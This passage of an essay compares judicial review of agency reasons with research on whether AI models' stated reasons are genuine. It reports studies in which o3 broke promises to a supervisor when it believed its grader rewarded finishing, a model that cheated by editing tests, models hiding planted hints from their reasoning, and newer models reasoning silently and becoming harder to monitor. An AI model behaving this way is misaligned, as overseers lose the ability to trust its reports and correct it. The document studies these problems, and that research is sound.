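By the same reasoning, if the agency's minimum is *a*, the court's minimum is *c* and the record costs *s*, the court's estimate is (*a* + *s* + 20) / 2. The agency has to raise this estimate to *c*, so it must spend *s* = 2*c* − *a* − 20. With minimums of 12 and 18, *s* is four. If the court would accept 16 lives, *s* is zero and the agency can win without explaining anything. The agency must spend two more for each extra life the court demands.

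The court is right only on average, because half the rules it upholds in this example will save between 16 and 18 lives, and it would have rejected those if it had known. But its only alternative is to cancel every rule, including those that save 20 lives. On this account, some ossification is deliberate, since the expense is meant to discourage rules that the agency doesn't value much.

Stephenson's model also predicts that stricter courts will not necessarily overturn more rules, because agencies will respond by writing better records and proposing fewer rules. Stiglitz's *Deference Realities* (2026) compared agencies' results in court across three historical periods with different standards for deferring to agencies, using language models trained on experts' annotations to classify the cases. It found no consistent link between the standards and how often agencies won. This fits Stephenson's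 prediction, but it could also have a simpler explanation, which is that judges pay little attention to the standards.

Judges sometimes seem impressed by length. When a federal appeals court upheld an OSHA safety rule in 1993, it remarked that the rule and its reasons took up "178 densely packed pages". But judges don't usually say they upheld a rule because its explanation took a lot of work, and agencies don't say they wrote a long explanation to prove their commitment. Stephenson replies that people can act on an intuition they have never put into words. He offers predictions that would distinguish his theory from others but does not test them.

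### When the signal fails

An explanation that takes a lot of work to produce shows how much an agency wants a rule, but not why. Stephenson considers an agency that also gains politically from its rule, perhaps because the burden falls on the president's opponents. Suppose the political gain is worth anything from zero to 20 lives to the agency and is unrelated to the number of lives the rule saves. The agency proceeds if the lives saved plus the political gain total at least 10, while the court wants the rule to save at least 15 lives.

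An agency that cared only about lives would not have to spend anything here, because the average of 10 and 20 is already 15. With the political motive, it would have to spend the equivalent of 15 lives before the court could expect the rule to save 15. Stephenson puts the amount at 10, but his calculation treats every total as equally likely, and totals near the middle are more likely when two separate amounts are added.

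Even with that large expense, some bad rules get through. The agency would pay it for a rule that saves six lives and has a political value of 20, since the total of 26 exceeds the 25 it needs. It would drop a rule that saves 14 lives and has a political value of 10, since that total is only 24. If the agency cared only about politics, the court could learn nothing about lives from its spending. The Commerce Department worked hard to obtain a request for its citizenship question. That effort was good evidence that Secretary Ross wanted the question, but it was no evidence that he wanted it for voting rights.

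The signal also fails if explanations become much easier to produce. Suppose 100 pages of respectable analysis cost OSHA the equivalent of one life, so that the court in the first example asks for 400 pages. OSHA then gets software that writes them for a hundredth of the cost. Writing 400 pages is now worthwhile for almost any rule that saves more than 12 lives. A court that has not noticed the change will think these rules save 18 lives on average, when they save about 16.

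A court that notices an agency has become better at writing records can ask for longer ones. Stephenson predicted that courts would raise their standards in this way, so the agency would gain no lasting advantage. In this example they would have to ask for 40,000 pages, which nobody could read. If writing takes no effort, no length is convincing. The court then goes back to its estimate of 16 and cancels every rule of this kind, including the ones that would save 20 lives.

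Stephenson, writing long before language models could produce such documents, suggests that an agency that doesn't know what its rule will do can still write an impressive record, but has to work harder to hide the gaps. A language model could remove much of that extra work. A court could instead look for work that might still be expensive, such as measuring the pollutant in 50 factories. But a model can justify its own decision in ten pages almost as easily as in one, so a supervisor learns very little from the length of the justification about how much work went into the decision.

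### Writing for the judge

An explanation that took a lot of work may still leave out how the agency decided. The political scientist Martin Shapiro wrote in 1988 that agencies dress up their guesses in "enormous, multi-layered costumes of technocratic rationality", and that they hire more lawyers to do it. Mark Seidenfeld, who generally defends hard-look review, accepts that agencies sometimes write records that have little to do with their decisions, but he thinks these cases are exceptions.

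In *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995), Wendy Wagner argued that agencies present policy choices as scientific findings because courts are reluctant to question an agency's science, while an openly political choice invites attack. Scientists can give large doses of a chemical to rats, but they usually can't establish by experiment what a small dose does to people over 30 years. Somebody has to decide how to estimate the human risk from the rat data and how much risk is acceptable, and those decisions are partly policy choices.

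The OSHA case about 428 contaminants shows how a court can encourage this. The judges complained that for most substances the agency had cited a few studies and set a limit without explaining why the studies required that number. But studies seldom require a particular number. Suppose they show harm at 80 units and are unclear below that. An official might choose 50 because 30 would close too many factories and 70 seems reckless. If she writes that, the factory owners and the workers can argue about whether she has the balance right. If she expects a court to demand a scientific basis for the number, she may instead write ten pages on why the studies support 50 and leave out her concern about closing factories.

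This is subtler than the pretext in the census case. The studies are real, and the official may sincerely believe they support her limit. Her reason is partly genuine, but it hides the choice people would most want to dispute. Hard-look review is unlikely to uncover that choice, because the explanation looks strongest where it relies on the science.

Wagner's argument rests on agencies' incentives and doesn't establish how often agencies give in to them. An agency could often admit that it made a policy judgment, because courts defer to agencies on policy as well as on facts, and in *Fox* the Supreme Court let an agency change course without a study proving that the change was right. But an agency's lawyers have to consider the risk that a court will undo several years' work, and they may reasonably prefer a justification that cites more science.

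### A model that learns what its grader wants

Developers give AI models a much more direct incentive to please a judge. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader (often another computer program) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers hope the model will learn to do what they want, but it may learn to do whatever the grader rewards. The two are hard to tell apart, because a model that has learned either one behaves the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

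In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated them by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who insisted on honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. None of the documents showed an AI acting on the preferences, so the models had no example to imitate.

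Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool. It could finish its programming task only by breaking that promise.

| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

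The early version's beliefs about the grader had some influence on its behavior, and the late version's had far more. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern when the model was under pressure to falsify a report. They also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, using four stages of the training run and 14 sets of tasks. On average, the later versions more strongly favored the grader over users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law. The results changed much less when the documents set two of those other parties against each other, so it is unlikely that the later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents.

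The researchers checked their method on three other models, each trained to please a known party, and it identified the right party in most tests. It was less reliable for the model trained to please users. They also tested a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests, and it followed the grader's preferences much more than the original model did. The main result comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. The extra training might also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not intend.

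The late version broke its promise less often than the early one when it believed the grader valued honesty. So training against a grader can produce good behavior, provided the grader rewards the right things and the model believes it is being graded. Defenders of judicial review would say roughly the same about agencies, which may reason carefully because a court will check. In both cases, the danger is that the agency or model may not care about what the reviewer was supposed to protect.

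The comparison has limits. An agency loses a case occasionally, and its staff also answer to Congress, the press and their own professional standards, whereas a grader scores a model repeatedly and each score helps to change the model. The experiment also measured what the models did, not whether they gave honest reasons for it, and some of them wrote openly about trying to please the grader. They may become less open if developers use the grader to discourage it, because penalizing a model for what it writes in its chain of thought can make the writing less revealing without changing the behavior that worried the developers.

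## What do experiments show about whether an AI's stated reasons are its real ones?

Most experiments on faithfulness use some form of counterfactual test. Researchers give a language model the same case twice, with one detail changed the second time, and check whether its answer changes. A court cannot run this test on an official, because it reviews a decision the official has already made.

### What makes a stated reason faithful

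*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for calling a chain of thought faithful. Its steps must be sound. They must be causally relevant, so that replacing a step with its opposite would change the answer. They must also be complete, disclosing everything that mattered to the decision, though they need not disclose every computation inside the model.

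A reason's causal relevance and completeness bear on whether it is genuine, while its soundness is about whether it is good. Researchers test causal relevance and completeness in different ways.

Suppose a model refuses Dana Ruiz's boathouse permit and gives flooding at the site as the reason. To test whether its explanation is complete, a researcher could add a note to the file that a senior official expects a refusal, then check whether the model follows the note and whether its explanation mentions it. To test causal relevance, meaning whether the stated reason affected the decision, the researcher could replace the flood survey with one that shows a dry site. If the model had instead cited the lack of a drainage plan, the researcher could add one and ask again.

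A model can pass one kind of test and fail the other when its stated reason is only part of its real one. It might approve the boathouse on a dry site, which shows that flooding mattered, but still have followed the official's note without mentioning it.

### Hints that models used without mentioning

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment in 2023, on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They gave the models a prompt with multiple-choice example questions whose correct answer was always in the same position. The models then often chose that position on a new question, even when it was wrong. Barez and colleagues recount that accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and that the models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers without mentioning the position.

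The result ruled out a simple picture in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer. The forum essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains this point and, as its title indicates, treats the stronger conclusions people have drawn as overstated. Both models predate today's reasoning models, so the experiment now matters mainly for its method.

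In 2025 Anthropic tested reasoning models with more explicit hints. In one, the model read that it had gained unauthorized access to a system and that the correct answer was A. Others attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, or placed it in the question's metadata or in a grading script. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, describes these hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025).

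These figures measure omissions and do not show that either model was trying to hide anything. METR also points out that some apparent uses of a hint may have been lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple-choice.

The figures also depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a program first searched the reasoning for telltale words, such as a reference to an answer key, and counted any match as faithful. If it found none, three other models judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint or only mentioned it. The first rule would count a model as having acknowledged an answer key even if it mentioned the key only to dismiss it. The researchers therefore had another model judge all 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer, to see where the choice of judge affected their conclusions.

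Different experiments can also give different figures for the same model. Barez and colleagues cite another study in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) reports that results also depend on where and how a cue reaches the model. A percentage for a model's faithfulness therefore means little unless the reader knows which hints and scoring rule produced it.

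*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) put the influence in the reasoning itself. The researchers inserted passages telling the model to leave out an expected name, such as Einstein's. Some gave a mild justification, that pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name, and others gave a hateful one, that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. The passages affected what the models wrote, but the models did not disclose this. This somewhat supports preferring a model's written reasoning to its later account of itself. But the researchers wrote the passages, and a model may rely less on reasoning it produces on its own.

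### Does the verdict depend on the law a model cites?

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, changed the factor that a model gives as its reason. They tested seven models that anyone can download and run, all small by current standards (8 billion to 70 billion parameters). They told each model to name the law or other authority it relied on and then give a verdict.

In the study's example, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters. Two prompts give these same facts, but one asks whether they violate Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and the other asks about Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applies the articles should probably find a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3.

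The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their outputs. Naming it was easy because the question usually contained the name, which the models tended to repeat in their first sentence. Their verdicts changed much less reliably when the researchers swapped the authority. The ranges below run from the least to the most responsive model.

| Material | What the researchers swapped | Verdict changed, all cases | Verdict changed, cases where the right answers differ |
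|---|---|---|---|
| European human rights cases | The article of the Convention | 31.0–58.6% | 21.4–53.3% |
| US Supreme Court opinions | The subject area in the question | 30.0–76.7% | 33.3–66.7% |
| Confidentiality agreements | The contractual obligation | 43.3–50.0% | 50.0–66.7% |
| Excerpts from US court decisions | The name of the precedent | 0.0–21.7% | Not tested |

The figures for all cases are hard to interpret, because a model that gives the same verdict under two different articles may have applied both correctly. For example, guards may have violated both articles if they beat the detainee and also read his letters, and there may be no violation if they did neither.

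Sadhu and colleagues dealt with this by running the test on cases where the two right answers differ, for example because the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation of exactly one of the two articles. A model that applied the law correctly would change its verdict every time. If legitimate agreement had caused most of the unchanged verdicts, the rate of change should have risen sharply. It rose for every model on the confidentiality agreements, though each model had only 10 to 12 cases. On each of the two sets of court cases, it rose for three of five models and fell for the other two.

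Even here, 100% is too high a standard, because models make ordinary mistakes. A model that uses the article but gets 20% of its answers wrong will change its verdict only when it is right about both articles or wrong about both, which happens in 68% of cases if its errors are independent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Qwen3-8B, one of the tested models, was right in 88.9% of the human rights cases, so its expected rate of change by the same calculation is about 80%, but its actual rate was only 48.1%. Llama-3.1-8B was right 69.0% of the time, which gives an expected rate of 57%, and its actual rate was 53.3%. This calculation is rough because it assumes equal accuracy on both articles, but it suggests that ordinary error explains most of Llama's shortfall from 100% and much less of Qwen's.

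Swapping the article also changes the question, so a new verdict might be a response to the new question in general and not to the particular law. The researchers tried to separate these effects in several ways:

- They reworded the question without changing its meaning. Verdicts in the human rights cases changed 13.8% to 23.3% of the time, which was less than half the rate for a real swap in every model tested.
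- They substituted a made-up authority with no legal standing. In the human rights cases, two of the five models changed their verdicts more often for this than for the real alternative.
- In the excerpts from US decisions, they replaced only the precedent's name, with "Doe v. Roe". The low rate of change there is weak evidence of unfaithfulness, because the rest of the excerpt often contained enough to identify the right holding. A human lawyer could probably have managed without the name too.

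Each model was tested on about 30 cases per task, so most differences between models could be due to chance. The gap between citing a law and depending on it is better supported because it appeared in all the models, including one with 70 billion parameters and one trained for legal reasoning. The models named the authority almost every time, whether or not it affected the verdict, so readers could learn very little from a citation about what the verdict depended on.

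The researchers also added a false "registry note" to the human rights cases, instructing the model to find a violation. The five models they tested did so 73.3% to 96.4% of the time, but that range overstates the note's effect because they would have found a violation in many of these cases anyway. Adding the note changed the models' original verdicts in 18.5% to 41.4% of cases.

### When a true reason changes nothing

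A decision can also stay the same because several reasons each support it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has more than $100,000 in assets and owns a suitable home, and either fact disqualifies it. The model's stated reason, that the assets are too high, is true, but if the family spends the money and applies again, the home will still disqualify it.

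Arunkumar studied seven sets of rules covering benefits and access to computer systems. In six of them, when two or more reasons applied, correcting any single one almost never reversed the refusal. This shows that a counterfactual test, like a comparator in court, can miss a reason that contributed to the result but was not necessary for it. The experiment does not measure whether models report their own reasons, because a fixed program made the decisions and the models only explained them.

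One remedy is to ask the model for all its reasons and then remove them together. If the model still refuses, something it did not mention must be enough to support the refusal. In Arunkumar's experiment, asking for every reason also produced more useful explanations from every open model that had room to improve.

### Supplying the fact that a model said was missing

When a model explains why it rejected an option, it often names something the option lacks. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) supplied the missing fact and asked again.

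Rastogi gave Llama-3.1-8B short profiles of six films and asked which of two films had the director who died later. The model chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. When asked what it had ruled out, it named *The Hole in the Wall* and gave as its reason that the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi then supplied the missing detail, adding a sentence to that profile that falsely dated the director's death to 2010, and the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. When Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence about Chilean football, the model kept its first choice.

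The irrelevant sentence serves as a control, since any edit might draw attention to a profile. Rastogi also added both sentences to another option, which the model had not mentioned. With no edit, the models repeated their original choice in all 1,264 trials, so random variation did not cause the switches.

The main run had three parts. The table's odds ratio is the number of items where only the missing fact moved the choice to the edited option, divided by the number where only the irrelevant sentence did.

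| Models | Options per question | Only the missing fact moved the choice | Only the irrelevant sentence moved it | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of three | 4 | 25 | 7 | 3.57 (1.54–8.26) |
| Second set of three | 4 | 10 | 6 | 1.67 (0.61–4.59) |
| First set again | 6 | 32 | 15 | 2.13 (1.16–3.94) |

Only the result in the first row remained statistically significant after Rastogi corrected for running 12 tests. Its odds ratio of 3.57 is based on 32 of about 380 items, and supplying the missing fact changed the choice in only about five more items per hundred than the irrelevant sentence did. The effect did not replicate in the second set of models, but that test had too few informative items to rule out an effect as large as the first.

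The strongest result was that, with six options, the same irrelevant sentence changed the model's choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected option the model had named than when he added it to the unmentioned one (36 items against 9). This effect was unrelated to the models' reasons. The named option was usually the runner-up, so a small change may have been enough to make the model choose it. A researcher who had tested only the missing fact could easily have mistaken the effect for evidence that the stated reason was genuine.

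Many of the reasons were also wrong. In about 32% of specific rejections, the stated reason was that a profile lacked something it actually contained. In a pilot, the models gave a reason of this kind in 20.8% of items unprompted and in 72.5% when Rastogi requested one, with almost no difference in accuracy.

Errors in the software that reads models' answers can distort this kind of research. Rastogi found that his program had recorded a rejected option as the model's choice in 17.1% of the responses he could check. Had he not corrected this, he would have reported six significant results instead of four. He concludes that it is "still unknown" whether the stated reason caused the original decision. Asking the model again produces a second decision based on different information, just as Ruiz's second application would.

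### What is known about frontier models

Rastogi tested models with up to 14 billion parameters, and Sadhu and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion, so their percentages may not apply to the most capable models available. Larger models had no consistent advantage in the legal experiment. The 70-billion-parameter model changed its verdict more than any other on the Supreme Court opinions (76.7%), but its rate of 40.0% on the human rights cases was within the range of the smaller models.

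Planted hints provide more direct evidence. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) gave medical questions to commercial versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. When a hint pointed to a wrong answer, Claude chose that answer 80% of the time, ChatGPT 74% and Gemini 85%, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. A doctor reading their explanations would have had little chance of discovering why the advice was wrong. These percentages may not hold for models the companies have released since.

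The models could use such a hint without writing anything down, because a model can read that the answer is C and answer C. The results might be different if the models had to work something out to use the hint.

### When the model has to write it down

METR tested this in 2025 on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B. It gave the models math problems they could not solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer outright, while others required a calculation or several steps of inference, such as working out a brainteaser in an email and adding four to the result. To determine which clues each model needed a chain of thought to use, METR measured how well it could interpret each clue without writing any reasoning.

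For clues that the model needed written reasoning to use, METR found only three of 21,272 attempts in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue, and those three may have been labeling errors.

This result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR counts this as faithful because it includes the important steps, even though the dream is false. Under a strict definition, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were unreliable even with complex clues.

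METR suggests treating a model's chain of thought more as a scratchpad than as the model's account of itself. A supervisor would then read it as evidence of what happened, the way the challengers in the census case read the Commerce Department's emails, rather than as an explanation to accept or reject. METR had a second model read the reasoning this way and judge whether the first model had used a clue. The second model caught 99.3% of the cases, and did almost as well with simple clues that the first model had not acknowledged.

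The monitor also wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest attempts, so if misconduct were rare, most of its flags would be false. If 10 of 10,000 attempts used a forbidden clue, it would catch about 10 and wrongly flag about 380. That could be acceptable for choosing which cases to investigate, but a flag alone would not prove that an explanation was false. METR also had to use an unusual prompt to make the models rely on clues consistently, so the monitor might do worse on ordinary tasks.

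*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates questions about process, such as which steps a model took, from questions about influence, or why it gave a particular answer. A model assessing a loan may have to write out the repayment calculation because it cannot do it otherwise, but it does not have to write that the applicant's surname made it choose a stricter limit. A reader would then see the calculation but not the reason for the refusal. This would explain how models can reveal nearly all their working on hard clues and still omit simple influences.

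### Is written reasoning becoming less informative?

Researchers increasingly study monitorability, which is how well a monitor can detect what an AI system is doing, especially when it misbehaves. METR's experiment showed that unfaithful reasoning can still help a monitor. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found most frontier reasoning models "fairly monitorable". Reading their reasoning worked much better than reading only their actions and final answers in almost every setting, and models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor. The following March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models have difficulty controlling what they write in their reasoning, which is reassuring because they will then have trouble hiding things there.

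Later evidence is less encouraging. In September, safety researchers said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, 2026). In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined two warning signs: how well a model can reason without writing anything down, and how well it can control its written reasoning. The first ability improves as pretraining makes the model better at predicting text. The second can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text that other models wrote. Wang and colleagues call these imperfect proxies but expect models to become harder to monitor as developers scale them up.

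The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, reached a similar conclusion in December. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. In one of the institute's tests, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out their working. Astra solved problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026).

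METR's experiment is less reassuring now because fewer tasks require written reasoning. A 2026 model may be able to process silently an influence that a 2025 model had to work through in writing. This doesn't show that newer models omit more of their reasons in ordinary use, since a model that can reason silently may still write its reasoning out.

Developers may be able to slow or partly reverse the trend. OpenAI found in 2025 that a smaller model reasoning for longer could match a larger one reasoning briefly and was easier to monitor, though it used more computing power. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training method that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. The method improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made less revealing. But reasoning can help predict a model's answer without disclosing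 what led to it, just as an officer's note saying "I am going to refuse this" predicts the decision without explaining it.

### Looking inside the model

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that a result came from something other than the written steps. Barez and colleagues describe a model that wrongly calculated the longest side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value, 13, in the next step without comment.

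Researchers can look for the source of an answer in the model's activations. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues recount, researchers traced the internal steps Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. They found ordinary addition running alongside a kind of lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and 60. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described only the textbook method of adding the digits and carrying the one. The arithmetic it described was sound, but the explanation left out part of what the model had done, which neither a reader nor a hint test would have revealed.

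Internal readings can also help show when a model settles on an answer. As the experiments on this question showed, a probe can sometimes predict the conclusion before the model writes its reasons. Sadhu and colleagues similarly estimated the model's current verdict at the end of each sentence. They never found a model settling on a verdict before it had named the law. But the models named the law in the first sentence, and the measurements began only when that sentence ended, so the method could hardly have detected an earlier verdict.

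Different measurements of the same model can also disagree. Rastogi recorded which option each model chose and measured the probability it assigned to each option. The two measures gave opposite results in four of his six comparisons of sentence placement, and none of the three explanations he tested accounted for this. He could not measure the probabilities for the one reasoning model because it always began its reply with reasoning instead of an answer.

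Altering an internal signal is a stronger test than reading it, but the alteration may change more than the researcher intended. Much of the detailed evidence also comes from small models. Models often have several routes to the same answer, so when researchers block one, the model may still reach the answer by another.

A model might have two internal routes to refusing Ruiz, one through the flood survey and one through her surname. Blocking only one might leave the refusal in place, so a researcher who tested each separately could wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The researcher would have to block both at once to see the effect, and would first have to suspect the surname.

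## What happens when an agency's own reasons come from an AI?

Several recent cases show that officials have begun to use language models to write or support the reasons that courts review. According to Caputo, US federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI and classed 445 of them as high-impact, though those figures cover much more than writing reasons.

### How ChatGPT helped to cancel 1,400 grants

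In early April 2025, more than 1,400 people and institutions learned that the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds scholarship, had canceled their grants, worth over $100 million in total. Judge Colleen McMahon found in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh had made the decision, rather than the agency itself. Both were in their twenties and came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body that President Trump created to cut spending. Neither had any experience in government or in judging grants.

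Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding projects connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and the agency's staff had rated each grant's connection to DEI. Fox looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated "N/A". He gave ChatGPT a short description of each one and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer in under 120 characters, beginning with "Yes" or "No" and then giving an explanation. He did not define DEI, and neither man read the grant applications.

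For one project, a history of how the plastics industry got cities to change their building codes, ChatGPT answered "Yes", restated the description and added "#DEI". Because the explanations were so poor, McMahon suggested that ChatGPT may have inferred that Fox wanted grounds for cancellation and supplied them. But the words "at all" in the question could also account for many of the positive answers. Fox's format also made the explanations less informative, because ChatGPT wrote each one after giving its answer, unless his version reasoned privately first.

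The grant holders never saw these explanations. Their letters said that the grants no longer served the agency's priorities and failed to comply with their terms, and that the agency was redirecting its money "in furtherance of the President's agenda". DOGE staff sent the letters under the name of the acting chairman, Michael McDonald, and apparently typed his signature. McDonald did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT. He had asked Fox to spare the projects whose explanations showed no DEI component, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused.

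When grant holders and scholarly associations sued, the government produced 27 documents as the administrative record, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete, and the government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which showed how Fox had chosen the grants.

McMahon held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. She did not decide whether they were arbitrary and capricious, because recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on her power to hear that claim, so her ruling doesn't settle whether a reason from a chatbot can pass hard-look review. But she rejected any attempt to blame ChatGPT, writing that when the government adopts an AI's classifications in its official actions, they become the government's own.

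McMahon also compared ChatGPT's answers on two projects about veterans. ChatGPT flagged a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans because it would recognize their contributions. It did not flag a project in which veterans and people in West Texas would discuss war literature, with the explanation that the project "focuses on veterans". McMahon concluded that the difference was race. The two descriptions also differed in other ways, so the comparison alone is weak evidence of what drove ChatGPT's answers. The evidence about Fox was much stronger. He testified that he agreed with ChatGPT about a documentary on a massacre of Black Americans because it focused on "a singular race".

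It is less clear how many grants ChatGPT's answers affected. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years, and McDonald testified that the aim was a "clean slate". Many of the grants might have been canceled regardless of ChatGPT's answers. McMahon held that canceling grants because of their association with the previous administration was also unlawful.

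### Faster rules and faster appeals

The Transportation Department, which oversees the safety of airplanes, cars and pipelines, plans to draft regulations with Google's Gemini model, according to ProPublica's *Government by AI* (2026). A presenter told staff in December 2025 that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing them, ProPublica reported. The department's general counsel said a draft rule should take no more than 20 minutes. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule that it had not yet published, according to Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations*.

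Nevada's unemployment agency has planned to have a Google model read the transcript and evidence from an appeal hearing and recommend a ruling with its own analysis. A human referee would then sign or revise the ruling. The state hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes, according to *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025). A referee can hardly check the draft against the whole hearing in five minutes. Factual mistakes may also be permanent, because a Nevada court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's.

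### May an agency rely on a chatbot's answer?

In The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*, the law professor Cary Coglianese describes asking ChatGPT whether the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) should tighten its limit on ozone in the air. ChatGPT recommended lowering the limit from 70 parts per billion to 60. In his view, the EPA could not lawfully adopt 60 on that recommendation alone and would still have to review the health evidence, compare other possible limits and explain its choice.

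Coglianese accepts that an agency may rely on an AI tool it has shown to work, and he thinks that deliberately refusing to use one that had proved better than people would almost certainly be arbitrary. But an agency can measure a tool's success only on tasks that recur. The EPA basically sets one national limit per pollutant, so it has no track record for checking ChatGPT's answer.

As a warning, he cites a DOGE review of contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Staff used a language model to find contracts that were not "directly supporting patient care", and it apparently flagged some that supplied critical safety equipment. The employee who wrote the program later said, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says."

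An agency could get around Coglianese's rule by taking the number 60 from ChatGPT and then producing a full analysis to support it. Jones and Ünel predict in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?* that a court would probably not ask how the agency had used AI if the published rule dealt properly with the evidence, the comments and the alternatives. They add that staff who ask a model to justify a standard may have no way to confirm that the justification reflects how the model reached its answer.

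In *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, Ping argues that, as a matter of law, a model's decisions must fit the evidence, that its explanations must be detailed enough for someone else to reproduce the result, and that they must match the process the model actually followed. Ping derives the last requirement from *Chenery* and does not think chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning steps, meets it yet. Models sometimes start on a sound line of reasoning and change course at the last minute. In one study Ping cites, writing out the steps reduced hallucinations (false or irrelevant statements) but made the remaining ones harder to detect.

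Experiments support Ping's doubts about chain of thought, but *Chenery* may not require as much as Ping suggests. Courts applying it ask which grounds an agency gave and when, not how anyone arrived at them. If an official checks a model's draft against the file and signs it, the agency has given its reason on time, just as if a junior lawyer had written the draft. Ping's requirement is closer to the census ruling, in which the Supreme Court rejected a reason that had played no significant part in the decision. The requirement matters most when the official signs without thinking, because the model has then effectively made the decision.

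### Does somebody have to think about the case?

Pasquale would require a human to do the reasoning except in simple, low-stakes matters such as red-light camera tickets. His main authority is an Australian case, *Tickner v Chapman*, in which a minister had to consider people's submissions about land that Aboriginal women regarded as sacred, and relied on a summary. The judges held that he had to apply his own mind to what people had written. On this view, a minister who signs reasons written by a model has not met this duty, even if the reasons are good.

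American law came close to requiring officials to do their own thinking in the first *Morgan* case, about stockyard fees, but the 1941 ruling in the same dispute makes it very hard for challengers to find out whether an official did so. Pasquale notes that American courts ask for an explanation, while Australian courts ask whether the official considered the matter, and a language model can easily supply an explanation.

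Officials relied on other people's summaries long before language models existed. Pasquale replies that models are different because a human clerk applies the law to a world the clerk has experienced, while a model predicts words. That difference may matter for the dignity of the person whose case it is, but the accuracy of the decision depends more on whether the official checks the clerk's or model's work. Pasquale concedes that it is hard to establish afterwards whether the official did so. Caputo suggests indirect signs that an official did not check, such as approving recommendations faster than anyone could read them or never rejecting one.

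Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, would adjust the strictness of review to the circumstances. They want courts to look harder in three situations:

- Congress left the agency with broad value judgments to make.
- The AI drafted the policy or produced the analysis, instead of finding or summarizing documents for experts to check.
- The policy affects people's rights or safety.

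An official who uses AI to find a technical fact and its source can check the source, but one who gives a model all the public comments and asks for a draft rule has handed over much of the reasoning. The distinction is sensible, but a court can apply it only if it knows what the AI did. In the humanities case, the judge learned this only after ordering the government to complete its record, so Orbea and Froude's approach would need a duty to disclose the use of AI from the start.

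### Caputo's proposal to review the system

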